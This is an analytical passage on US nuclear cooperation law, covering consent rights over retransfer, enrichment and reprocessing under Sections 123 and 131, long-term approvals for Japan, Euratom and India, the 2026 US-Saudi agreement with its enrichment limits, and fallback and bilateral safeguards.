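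A second Japanese utility, Kansai Electric, wanted to send 29 tons of fuel to La Hague under a contract signed in 1975. It did not claim a shortage of storage, but said that it faced heavy penalties if the fuel did not leave on time. President Carter decided to allow the shipment and to consider others under contracts from before 1977, which Japan, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain had. Joseph Nye of the State Department argued that inflexibility would reduce US influence in an international study of the fuel cycle, which the United States hoped to use to win support for alternatives to reprocessing.

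American officials had asked to see the contracts, but the Japanese side refused, citing commercial confidentiality. The officials relied on a Japanese government briefing and one utility's account of the main terms. The NRC received no formal request for its views on the Kansai shipment until after the President had decided. Paul Findley, a Republican congressman who had helped write the law, told officials they had "found a way to undermine the effectiveness of the act".

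For both transfers, the administration did require Japan to get separate American consent before it could have the plutonium back. NRDC thought this requirement would have little practical effect, because once a utility had paid for reprocessing and the plutonium existed, it would be "virtually impossible" to deny Japan access to it. The United States approved the TEPCO request and similar ones until 1988, when it gave Japan advance consent for 30 years. It also approved the return of plutonium by sea. This was roughly what NRDC had predicted, although a new administration that viewed reprocessing more favourably had taken office in the meantime.

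### How many requests, and how many refusals

The notices show that requests are common but do not give a total. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2015) was one of at least three published on 2 July that year. Some requests involve very large quantities. The department's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2022) covered two shipments of natural uranium from Canada to enrichment plants in the Netherlands and Germany, each containing 640 tonnes of uranium. Requests for reprocessing were much rarer in the 1970s. Nye said the government had approved three between April 1977 and the TEPCO case.

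Refusals are harder to find, because Section 131 requires a notice only when the department proposes to approve a request. If officials turn down a request, or the applicant withdraws it after an informal warning, the department does not have to publish anything in the Federal Register. The published record would therefore look like a long series of approvals even if refusals were frequent.

The evidence for Japan is better. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, which this non-proliferation group gave to Congress on the proposed 1988 agreement, says that the United States had granted every Japanese request to use plutonium, some in batches. The group opposed giving up case-by-case review, so it had little reason to exaggerate how easily Japan obtained approval.

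The United States used its power mainly to delay transfers and attach conditions. According to NRC papers, it told everyone involved in long-term reprocessing contracts with British and French companies not to assume approval over the life of the contracts. One proposal, in a memorandum in the NRC files, was to ask utilities to commit to expanding their storage or give an acceptable explanation of why they could not. In return, the United States would approve the transfers they needed in the meantime, in a way that "minimizes the appearance" of American acquiescence in reprocessing. Nye said that some utilities had expanded their storage partly because of such pressure, so the consent right had some effect even without refusals.

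Officials also applied the procedure to other countries. Papers held by the NRC include the Department of Energy's analysis of a Spanish utility's request to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing and storage of the recovered plutonium. Three agreements instead approved transfers to England or France in advance. GAO concluded that the law permitted this as well as case-by-case review, although Congress had expected shorter arrangements that it could oversee.

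### Know-how and the South Korean reactor dispute

Paragraph 5 does not cover unclassified reactor designs, which an engineer can take abroad without shipping any hardware. The main control on these designs is the Department of Energy's Part 810 regulations, which apply to assistance with producing special nuclear material outside the United States. In practice, according to Kerr and Nikitin, the regulations mostly concern reactor designs, operating information, training and fuel manufacture.

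The Secretary of Energy gives a general authorisation for some activities and destinations, and others need specific permission. The Energy Department must get the State Department's agreement and consult the NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense before giving specific permission. A Section 123 agreement counts in a country's favour, and most generally authorised destinations have one.

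The dispute over South Korea's reactor exports concerned Part 810. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), a state-controlled company, sells a reactor called the APR1400, which is based on an American design that Westinghouse now holds the rights to. In October 2022 Westinghouse sued KHNP and its parent company in a federal court in Washington. It argued that the APR1400 still contained its technology, and that KHNP therefore needed authorisation under Part 810 before sharing the design with Poland, the Czech Republic or Saudi Arabia.

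The case resembles a retransfer under Section 123, since technology that one country had received from the United States was about to go to another. But the lawsuit concerned know-how, because KHNP was offering to build new reactors rather than pass on an American reactor or American fuel.

KHNP had tried to notify the Department of Energy of its Czech bid, but the department returned the filing because such reports must come from a US person. In practice, KHNP therefore needed help from Westinghouse, its competitor for the contract. The court dismissed the lawsuit in September 2023, holding that the Atomic Energy Act leaves enforcement to the Attorney General and gives a private company no right to sue. It did not decide whether KHNP needed authorisation, and the question remained open when the companies settled on confidential terms in January 2025.

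## Consent before material is enriched or reprocessed

In addition to retransfer consent, which governs where US-obligated material may go, a partner needs alteration consent for what it does to the material at home. Under paragraph 7 of Section 123, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a partner needs American approval to enrich or reprocess covered material. It also needs approval for any other change "in form or content" to the most sensitive materials and to anything that has been inside a reactor.

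The words "form or content" cover work that few people would call reprocessing. A laboratory needs approval to cut up a used fuel rod for examination, and a factory needs approval to press separated plutonium into new fuel. A factory doesn't need approval to turn fresh low-enriched uranium into fuel pellets, because the rule excludes uranium enriched to 20 percent or less that has never been in a reactor.

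### Material outside the veto

The United States has no say over material that is not US-obligated. A partner that mines its own uranium, or buys it free of US conditions, can enrich it in a plant of its own design without US consent. The Arms Control Association (2026) points out that Saudi Arabia could lawfully do this under IAEA safeguards.

The veto's importance therefore depends on how much of a country's nuclear industry is American. For example, a country with its own enrichment plant and one reactor from the United States can enrich unobligated uranium freely. Once it loads the resulting fuel into the American reactor, it needs US approval to reprocess that fuel. If it burns the same fuel in a reactor of its own, the United States has no veto at any stage.

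### The promise that the UAE made

The United Arab Emirates accepted a much broader restriction in its 2009 agreement. Under the text that Kerr and Nikitin quote, it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", and it may not carry out any activity there related to enrichment or reprocessing. The ban applies regardless of where the uranium or technology comes from. If the UAE breaks it, the United States can end cooperation and demand its exports back. The ban covers only activities within the UAE, so the country can still buy enriched fuel from abroad.

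A ban is also easier to check than a consent requirement. To enforce paragraph 7, American officials need to know which material in a plant is US-obligated, and their records of material abroad are poor. Under the UAE's ban, any enrichment or reprocessing plant would be a breach, whatever material it held.

A State Department spokesman called the UAE agreement "the gold standard" in 2010. Members of Congress often use the term to mean the Additional Protocol as well, which the UAE had to bring into force before the United States would license exports. President Obama had told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region, but in December 2013 his administration announced that it would not require every partner to forgo enrichment and reprocessing as the UAE had. Vietnam's 2014 agreement has only a statement in the preamble that Vietnam intends to rely on international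 markets for its fuel.

The UAE protected itself against being the only country to make this concession. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the country's agreement allows revision if a neighbour obtains more permissive terms from the United States.

### The timely warning test

When the Secretaries of Energy and State assess the proliferation risk of a reprocessing request, they must give the most weight to "timely warning" of a diversion. The U.S. Code describes this as warning "well in advance of the time" at which a state without nuclear weapons could turn the material into a bomb.

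The full test applies to plants that had neither reprocessed power-reactor fuel nor received American approval to do so by 10 March 1978. For older plants, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. Section 131 has no such test for enrichment. A partner still needs approval to enrich US-obligated uranium, but the law does not require officials to consider how much warning they would have if the partner misused the plant.

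In *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, a critique of American policy, Greenberg (2019) writes that timely warning is a stricter standard than the IAEA's. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within the time it would take to convert the material for a weapon. If a country would need ten weeks and inspectors discover the loss in week nine, they have met the IAEA's aim, but other governments have only one week to respond.

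Congress did not specify how much warning is enough, or what evidence officials should use. Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, one of the law's main sponsors, concluded that the test was essentially technical, and that officials should compare how quickly they would learn of a diversion with how quickly the country could build a bomb. GAO did not go quite as far, but it considered the technical estimate of conversion time crucial. When the Reagan administration assessed Japan in 1987, it also considered the country's industry, scientific capabilities, and political and trade indicators.

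Greenberg objects that the law already requires the Secretaries to assess the overall risk of proliferation, so a timely warning test made up of the same political factors would add nothing. This is a persuasive reading of the text. But an advanced industrial country might never pass a purely technical test, because it could probably make a weapon from separated plutonium quite quickly, yet Section 131 states that it is not meant to prohibit reprocessing "permanently or unconditionally".

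### From single shipments to 30-year approvals

Before 1978 the United States granted reprocessing requests "almost as a matter of course", according to a law review article that Greenberg cites. The Carter administration was much more reluctant. In 1977 it negotiated with Japan over a new plant at Tokai, where Japan needed American consent to reprocess US-supplied fuel. In September the two governments agreed to a two-year trial covering up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel, so Japan would need further consent to reprocess more. After the 1978 Act, the administration continued to judge each shipment separately, as it did with the fuel from Fukushima.

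The United States could decide each case afresh, but this made planning difficult for a partner whose plants and contracts would run for decades. In July 1981 President Reagan announced that the United States would not "inhibit or set back civil reprocessing" in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, where it posed no proliferation risk. A year later the State Department said it would grant some approvals for the life of "specific, carefully defined programs".

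The table shows the main forms that consent has taken since then.

| Partner | In force | What the United States approved in advance | What still needs American agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden and Norway | 1984 | Reprocessing at La Hague in France or Sellafield (formerly Windscale) in England | Return of the separated plutonium |
| Japan | 1988 | Reprocessing in Europe and in Japan, including at plants not yet built | Activities outside the approved programme |
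| Euratom | 1996 | Reprocessing at any plant that Euratom designates | No individual reprocessing decision |
| India | 2008, with procedures from 2010 | Reprocessing at two new plants under IAEA safeguards | Any further plant |
| South Korea | 2015 | No enrichment | Enrichment below 20 percent, through a joint commission |

The approvals for Sweden and Norway were fairly narrow, because both plants were in countries that already had nuclear weapons. They lasted for the 30-year life of the agreements, although the United States could end them in "exceptional circumstances". Opponents challenged the agreements in court, but in 1985 a federal judge dismissed the case as a political question without ruling on whether the law allowed advance consent.

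Japan had no nuclear weapons and wanted to reprocess at home. Its agreement contains the consent rights that Section 123 requires, and a separate implementing agreement gives US consent for the whole period. The United States may suspend its approval only "in the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern". The decision must come from the highest levels of government, and the suspension must be as limited and as short as possible. Greenberg considers this right to suspend unworkable in practice.

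The NRC and the Defense Department both opposed the agreement. GAO concluded that nobody could confidently predict Japan's technical capabilities, the quality of safeguards or relations between the two countries over 30 years. The Senate nevertheless defeated a resolution of disapproval by 53 to 30. The agreement's first 30 years ended in July 2018, and it now continues until one side ends it. Greenberg describes the consent as lasting for the life of the agreement, so it presumably continues too.

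Euratom obtained the most generous terms. According to Greenberg, Article 8 of its agreement authorises reprocessing at plants Euratom chooses, and the agreement gives the United States no right of consent. Yet the executive branch treats the agreement as meeting all the conditions of Section 123, so it must regard the approval written into the agreement as the "prior approval" that paragraph 7 requires. The original term ended on 12 April 2026, but the agreement renews automatically for five years at a time.

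### Conditions for India and South Korea

India received long-term consent on the condition that it first build a new national reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. A subsequent arrangement signed on 30 July 2010 set the procedures for two such plants. It also describes how American officials can inspect physical security there and get information about it. The cooperation agreements that GAO audited gave them no such right, so India accepted more in this respect than those partners had. Congress had 30 days of continuous session to disapprove the arrangement but did not.

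Under the 2015 agreement with South Korea, the two governments can later agree, through a high-level commission, that South Korea may enrich uranium to less than 20 percent. The United States had been wary of South Korea's fuel-cycle ambitions since the country's reprocessing plans of the 1970s, and it opposed using this option until President Trump reversed the policy in November 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments were still negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme in September 2026, and the United States would not supply the technology. The Carnegie Endowment describes Washington as now open to reprocessing as well.

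### What the Saudi agreement allows

Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade to promise, as the UAE had, not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It plans to develop what its energy minister called in 2023 the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", and to export some of the fuel. The Trump administration stopped insisting on the promise, and the two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026 that would last 30 years.

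The Arms Control Association has reviewed the text, and describes the following route to enrichment:

1. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. It considers the commercial case, the choice of technology, the IAEA's ability to apply safeguards, and the risk of proliferation.
2. After the study, they consult on transferring sensitive facilities or technology, and on the domestic approvals that a transfer would require.
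3. Uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing".
4. Enrichment is initially to no more than 5 percent uranium-235.
5. The limit can rise to 20 percent after another joint study devoted to enrichment at that level. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from a Washington think tank that opposes the deal, puts the ceiling at just under 20 percent.

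None of these steps legally obliges the United States to agree, so it keeps its veto. The clause is much closer to the South Korean procedure than to the advance consent that Japan received. President Trump has gone further and denied that the deal permits enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is true only in that the agreement does not authorise enrichment yet.

The possible transfer of technology departs further from past US practice than the consent clause does. The United States gave Japan and Euratom permission to process material in their own plants, whereas the Saudi study will look at American technologies that could be "deployed" in Saudi Arabia. The United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state without nuclear weapons. The agreement does rule out sharing some Restricted Data, such as centrifuge designs.

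#### How much the 5 and 20 percent limits protect

Both limits allow more progress towards a weapon than the percentages suggest, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). To turn *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste takes

SWU = *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)],

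and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies the formula to 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent, which is weapons grade, and assumes that the waste contains 0.3 percent.

| Starting material | Amount needed | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.711 percent) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | None |
| Uranium at 5 percent | 19 kg | 56 SWU | 71 percent |
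| Uranium at 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90 percent |

A country with a stock of 5 percent uranium has done more than two-thirds of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, and raising the limit to 20 percent would cut the remaining work by two-thirds. The limits are useful because inspectors who found uranium above the permitted level would have clear evidence of a breach. But the limits would not give the United States much time to respond if Saudi Arabia took over the plant.

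#### The unpublished side letters

The agreement does not specify how an American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would work, and says only that the two sides will develop "arrangements and procedures". Two side letters, which the administration gave to Congress but has kept classified, may contain more detail.

Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would keep the technology secret. Information could leak during the joint study, or when Saudi regulators and the IAEA ask how the plant works. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant if relations broke down.

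The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support an American plant, Saudi Arabia could develop its own enrichment programme after ten years, or turn to another supplier. This seems to mean that it would not do so before then. If so, the United States has obtained a temporary version of the UAE's promise, which would cover uranium that paragraph 7 does not. That would be a significant advantage of the deal, but outsiders cannot assess it while the letters are secret.

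### The Saudi agreement in Congress

President Trump approved the agreement on 16 July, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July. The next day Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia's joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, though the agreement's text contains no such condition.

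Sources differ on when the review in Congress began. AGSI gives 24 July as the date of submission. The Arms Control Association gives 24 August, which is the date of the administration's letter to the Speaker of the House and is almost certainly right. *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (Lee, Kim and Madhani, 2026) also reported that the document had arrived that Monday. The document was entirely classified at first, which the article described as unusual for such an agreement. The main text was public by early September.

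Members of both parties had previously wanted stricter terms. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio was a senator, he and Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment and reprocessing and adopt the Additional Protocol. The bill did not pass. In November 2025 the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and its senior Democrat called for the gold standard.

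On 15 October Markey and another Democratic senator, Jeff Merkley, introduced a resolution of disapproval. The Senate could vote on it after 29 November (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). On 1 December the two senators expected the vote within days (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Even if both chambers passed the resolution, Trump could veto it. On 3 December AGSI still expected the agreement to take effect later that month.

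The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted in July that if the review did not finish in time, the administration would have to submit the agreement to the next Congress, which might be less favourable. Democrats won both chambers of that Congress in the November elections.

The new Congress could also make cooperation difficult after the agreement takes effect by passing a law that attaches conditions to exports, although Trump could veto that too. Congress did this to China in 1985, when it approved a cooperation agreement but blocked export licences until the President certified that China had met certain conditions. President Clinton made that certification in January 1998, more than 12 years later.

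### The dispute over advance consent

Supporters of advance consent argue that partners will accept American conditions only if those conditions are predictable. If every shipment depends on a decision in Washington, a partner has a reason to buy reactors and fuel elsewhere, and the United States then has no control over how they are used. Their best example is Japan, whose previous agreement dated from 1968. The United States offered Japan long-term approval and in return obtained a new agreement that contained the conditions of the 1978 Act. It gave up little in practice, since it had granted every earlier Japanese request to use plutonium.

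Greenberg objects on legal grounds that Congress meant the United States to keep its right of consent for later use. Paragraph 7 forbids reprocessing without "prior approval", and he sees no real difference between an agreement that approves all future reprocessing and one that contains no right of approval. He also points out that Section 131 requires officials to consider the risk "at the time that approval is requested". Nobody can make that judgement 30 years before the reprocessing takes place.

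Section 131 gives some support to the other side. It requires officials to handle requests faster if an agreement already sets out the "terms and conditions" for approval, so Congress expected some of the work to happen in advance. Greenberg replies that setting conditions for approval is different from granting it. His argument fits the wording better, but he accepts that it would probably fail in court because Congress has repeatedly allowed such agreements to take effect.

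Critics also worry about precedents, and the agreements of 1984, 1988 and 1996 support their concern. US approval expanded with each one, from two plants in nuclear-weapon states to plants in Japan, and then to any plant that Euratom chose. The Saudi agreement contains no advance consent, but it could have a similar effect because the UAE could now ask to revise its own terms. Iran would also be less likely to accept a long ban on enrichment if Saudi Arabia might have an enrichment plant within a few years.

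According to FDD (2026), the Trump administration has hinted that Saudi Arabia might otherwise obtain enrichment technology from another supplier such as China. The Arms Control Association doubts this. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines call for an Additional Protocol or an approved alternative before any such transfer, and neither has supplied the technology to Saudi Arabia so far. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of a reactor, so it has a commercial reason not to help a customer make its own.

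Generous terms also do not guarantee sales. The Bush administration predicted that its agreement with India would lead to orders for American reactors, but no US company has sold one there since 2008.

The case for flexibility is stronger for a country such as Japan, which already had a reprocessing plant, than for Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and no enrichment plant, and a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency describes some of its uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman also said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

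Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* proposes a compromise. American companies would build the first Saudi reactors, and Saudi Arabia would invest in an enrichment business in the United States, but the agreement would not authorise an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. This would avoid most of the risk. But Saudi Arabia had held out for years to keep the option of enriching at home, so it might not have signed.

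## Safeguards if international inspection fails

American consent rights are of little use if nobody checks what a partner does with its material. Section 123 agreements normally leave those checks to the IAEA. Paragraph 1 of Section 123 (GovInfo) requires safeguards to continue after the agreement ends, but the IAEA might stop inspecting while the partner still has the items. A partner could leave the NPT and expel the inspectors, or a war or a lack of money could keep them away. Fallback safeguards are the substitute inspections that an agreement provides for in that event, carried out by the United States or another body that both governments accept.

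The table compares them with three arrangements that they resemble.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | What it covers | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | IAEA | All nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities | Continuously |
| Additional Protocol | IAEA | More sites and information, including places the state has not declared | Alongside comprehensive safeguards |
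| Bilateral measures | The two governments, a joint body or the IAEA | Whatever the governments agree | Alongside IAEA inspection |
| Fallback safeguards | The supplier or another agreed body | Items covered by the Section 123 agreement | Only if the IAEA is not applying its safeguards |

Argentina and Brazil, for example, have a joint system for accounting for nuclear material, in addition to IAEA inspection. The US visits that GAO audited are also bilateral, but those teams look at physical security and do not verify how much material a site holds.

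### When Americans did the inspecting

The United States signed its first Section 123 agreement, with Turkey, in 1955, two years before the IAEA was founded. There were no international inspectors yet, so the United States kept the right to inspect its own exports. Agreements of the period typically allowed the US Atomic Energy Commission to review reactor designs, demand operating records and send staff to account for the material. The United States made an exception for Euratom, which could use its own inspectors.

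Once the IAEA had built up an inspectorate, the United States began to transfer its inspections to the agency. The first transfer was in Japan in 1963, under an agreement between the two governments and the IAEA, and similar three-party agreements with other countries followed. Many governments preferred international inspectors to American ones. A common inspectorate also made it harder for a rival supplier to win orders by offering less strict inspections.

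The United States kept its own rights in these arrangements. Its 1972 agreement with South Korea, for example, suspended them "during the time and to the extent that" the United States agreed that IAEA safeguards met the need. Under this wording, the rights would revive without any new negotiation as soon as the United States stopped agreeing. But this could happen only while an agreement containing them was in force, and the United States has since replaced many of the old agreements, including South Korea's. Whether it could send inspectors to a particular country today therefore depends mainly on that country's current agreement.

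The IAEA's standard comprehensive safeguards agreement suspends the agency's safeguards under other agreements while it is in force. If a partner left the NPT, its comprehensive agreement would lapse. The first fallback could then be for the IAEA to resume inspecting the American items alone under an older three-party agreement, if that agreement was still valid.

Taiwan shows how useful a three-party agreement can be. The IAEA stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1971 but continued to inspect there under an agreement that also included the United States.

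### Three versions of the fallback

The old agreement with South Korea gave the United States the strongest position. If its suspended rights came back into effect, the United States could send personnel with access to "all places and data necessary to account for" the covered material. It had to consult South Korea about whom to send, and either government could ask for South Korean officials to accompany the US personnel.

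Later agreements usually replace this right of access with a duty to set up a new system. The UAE's 2009 agreement requires the two governments to immediately make arrangements that follow IAEA principles and provide "assurance equivalent to that intended to be secured by the system they replace".

India obtained much weaker wording. Under Article 10 of its agreement with the United States, if the IAEA decides it can no longer apply safeguards, supplier and recipient "should consult and agree on appropriate verification measures". The two governments announced on 27 July 2007 that they had agreed on the text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, and the State Department released it a week later as *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007).

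| | South Korea, 1972 | UAE, 2009 | India, signed in 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | The United States no longer agrees that IAEA safeguards meet the need | Either government learns that the IAEA is not applying safeguards, or will not | The IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards |
| Who inspects | American personnel | Left to the new arrangements | Left to the two governments to agree |
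| American access | A right | No automatic right, but a duty to make equivalent arrangements | No automatic right, only an expectation that the governments will consult and agree |
| If the partner refuses or talks fail | The United States can end cooperation and demand its exports back | No default inspector, though the United States could treat a refusal as a breach | No default inspector, though the United States could move to end cooperation |

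The trigger for India's clause may be its weakest part. Suppose India turned inspectors away from an American-supplied reactor, and the IAEA spent a year trying to negotiate their return. The agency would have good reason not to declare safeguards impossible, since that would mean admitting the talks had failed. Until it did, India's fallback clause would not apply, even though nobody was inspecting the reactor. Under the UAE's wording, the missed inspections would be enough to trigger the fallback.

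The UAE's clause also sets equivalence as the standard for the new system, so American negotiators could reject an offer of, say, one visit a year as inadequate. The word "appropriate" in the other clause gives them a much weaker basis for objecting. But neither clause would get an inspector into a plant if the government refused to negotiate. Only the South Korean text settled in advance who would inspect and what they could see.

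### Did India's wording meet the law?

A determination by President Bush, published on GovInfo, exempted India's agreement from paragraph 2 of Section 123, which requires IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities. It did not exempt the agreement from paragraph 1, so the agreement still had to guarantee continuing safeguards on American exports.

Congress had also addressed the problem in the Hyde Act, the 2006 law that made the deal possible. The Act makes it US policy to ensure that India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA can "reliably safeguard any export or reexport" of nuclear material and equipment to India. It also calls for appropriate assurance that other arrangements consistent with paragraph 1 will follow quickly if the IAEA cannot carry out safeguards.

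India's wording arguably falls short because paragraph 1 requires a guarantee that safeguards will continue, while an undertaking to consult guarantees only that the governments will talk. If the IAEA stopped inspecting and the two governments couldn't agree on a replacement, American reactors and fuel in India would have no safeguards. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had also ruled out the obvious replacement, telling the Indian parliament in August 2006 that there was no question of letting American inspectors roam around the country's nuclear facilities.

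On the other side, paragraph 1 requires only safeguards "as set forth in the agreement" and does not mention American inspectors or a fallback. India agreed to permanent IAEA safeguards on what the United States supplied, and the consultation clause adds to that promise. The Bush administration exempted the agreement only from paragraph 2, in effect taking the position that the text satisfied paragraph 1.

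I think the administration had the better argument on paragraph 1, because the phrase "as set forth in the agreement" leaves the method to the negotiators.

The wording is harder to reconcile with the Hyde Act. A promise that the two sides "should consult and agree" gives little assurance that they will put a substitute in place quickly, particularly when one side has already rejected the most likely one. Congress approved the agreement anyway, which settled the matter politically.

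A related dispute concerned how long the IAEA's own safeguards in India would last. The Hyde Act required the President to determine that they would apply permanently to all facilities, equipment and material that India declared civilian. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India apparently saw no obligation to accept permanent safeguards on reactors it had built itself, and it linked safeguards on them to continued supplies of foreign fuel. India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA mentions "corrective measures" without defining them. Carnegie took this to mean that India might remove its own reactors from safeguards if the fuel stopped.

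The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the agency's board on 1 August 2008 that its safeguards are of indefinite duration, not perpetual. An arrangement of indefinite duration can still end, so his statement did not resolve the problem. The United States would be most likely to stop supplying fuel after an Indian nuclear test, so India could end some inspections just when other governments most wanted them. Paragraph 1 covers only items under the American agreement, so it would not help with an Indian-built reactor that had never used American material.

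### Has the United States ever used a fallback?

There appears to be no public case of the United States invoking a fallback article because the IAEA had stopped inspecting. Private consultations might have left no public trace, but a new inspection arrangement probably would have left one. Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act counts arrangements for applying safeguards as subsequent arrangements, so the Department of Energy would normally have to publish a notice before one took effect. The lack of a known case is therefore some evidence that none occurred. It is better evidence than the lack of published refusals of retransfer requests, because refusals require no notice.

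One likely reason is that the IAEA has seldom lost all access to a country. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and the agency now monitors the country mainly by satellite, according to *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. North Korea has no Section 123 agreement, so the United States had no fallback safeguards to invoke. Even with such an agreement, a government that had just expelled international inspectors would very probably have refused American ones.

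A fallback is more likely to work when the partner is still cooperative and the problem is with the IAEA. If the agency ran short of money, for example, a friendly government might readily accept inspectors from the United States or a regional body. This protection is useful, but it would not help much if a government had decided to build a bomb, which is the case that worries non-proliferation officials most.

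Poor US records of nuclear material abroad would also hamper fallback safeguards. Unless the partner or the IAEA shared its own records, US inspectors would have to reconstruct years of deliveries, fuel use and transfers before they could tell whether anything was missing.

### The Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement

Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a Bilateral Safeguards Agreement in July 2026, alongside their Section 123 agreement. The IAEA would carry out the inspections, although the name suggests that the United States would.

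The two governments negotiated it because Saudi Arabia would not adopt the Additional Protocol. A 2019 law prohibits the President from sending Congress the required proliferation assessment for a partner that is not implementing the protocol, according to Kerr and Nikitin. The prohibition ends 90 days after the President sends a report explaining how the agreement would advance American security without contributing to proliferation. It does not apply to governments that had an agreement in effect on 19 June 2019. Davenport (2026) writes in *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* that the Trump administration submitted its report on Saudi Arabia around 24 November 2025.

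Saudi Arabia already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but for years a small quantities protocol suspended most of its procedures. The IAEA offers these protocols to states with very little nuclear material. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol with effect from 31 December 2024, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The ordinary inspection rules have applied in full only since then.

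#### What the IAEA would receive

The extra measures apply at "covered sites". Any enrichment, reprocessing, uranium conversion, fuel fabrication or related research under the Section 123 agreement must take place at one of them. The Arms Control Association, which has reviewed the text, describes a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia gives the IAEA a list of covered sites and describes the use and contents of the buildings where cooperation takes place. It also reports related research, manufacturing, imports from the United States and exports of covered material.
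2. It provides a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities and updates the information every year.
3. The IAEA can visit any place on a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if its inspectors are already there. It can take environmental samples at specific locations, but it must keep the number of visits to the minimum consistent with the agreement's purpose.
4. If a visit does not resolve the agency's question, the United States and Saudi Arabia must immediately consult the agency about how to resolve it.

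The notice periods match those in the Additional Protocol. The main difference is where inspectors can go.

#### Would these measures be enough?

In its report to Congress, the administration argued that the agreement would equip IAEA inspectors to confirm that nobody had diverted nuclear material. The agreement would focus the additional checks on the most sensitive areas of cooperation, including enrichment. The administration promised not to transfer any nuclear material, equipment or components under the Section 123 agreement until the safeguards agreement was in force. It also argued that American involvement in the Saudi programme would keep competitors from gaining influence there.

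The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the arrangement "very satisfactory" on 18 November 2026 and said it was "fully aligned" with the agency's legal framework, according to Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* (2026). His support matters because his inspectors would have to make the system work. However, The Jerusalem Post noted that he is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. Grossi acknowledged that the Additional Protocol gives inspectors more access.

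Critics mainly object that the agreement would do little to help find secret work elsewhere. In *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the Arms Control Association points out that the IAEA would not gain "complementary access", the power under the Additional Protocol to follow up evidence at undeclared sites.

Suppose Saudi Arabia made centrifuge parts in a workshop that was not on a covered site and held no uranium. Under the Additional Protocol, it would have to declare the workshop, and the IAEA could ask to visit if it suspected that a declaration was incomplete. The bilateral agreement would not cover the workshop. Routine inspection under the comprehensive agreement would not cover it either, because there would be no nuclear material to check. The IAEA could request a special inspection, but it has very rarely used that power, and North Korea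 refused such a request in 1993.

Grossi told his board that Saudi Arabia would open "any sites" where it enriches, converts or reprocesses material or makes fuel, according to Al-Monitor. Taken literally, this would include plants built without American help. The text quoted by the Arms Control Association is narrower, because it refers to activities "undertaken pursuant to" the Section 123 agreement. Saudi Arabia would still have to declare an independent enrichment plant under its comprehensive agreement, but the shorter notice periods and additional reporting might not apply there.

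The Arms Control Association also warns that Saudi uranium mining and milling would fall outside the bilateral agreement if no Americans took part. This gap may be smaller than it appears, because the comprehensive agreement already requires Saudi Arabia to declare a plant for milling uranium ore, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Saudi Arabia denied press reports in 2020 that China was helping to build such a plant.

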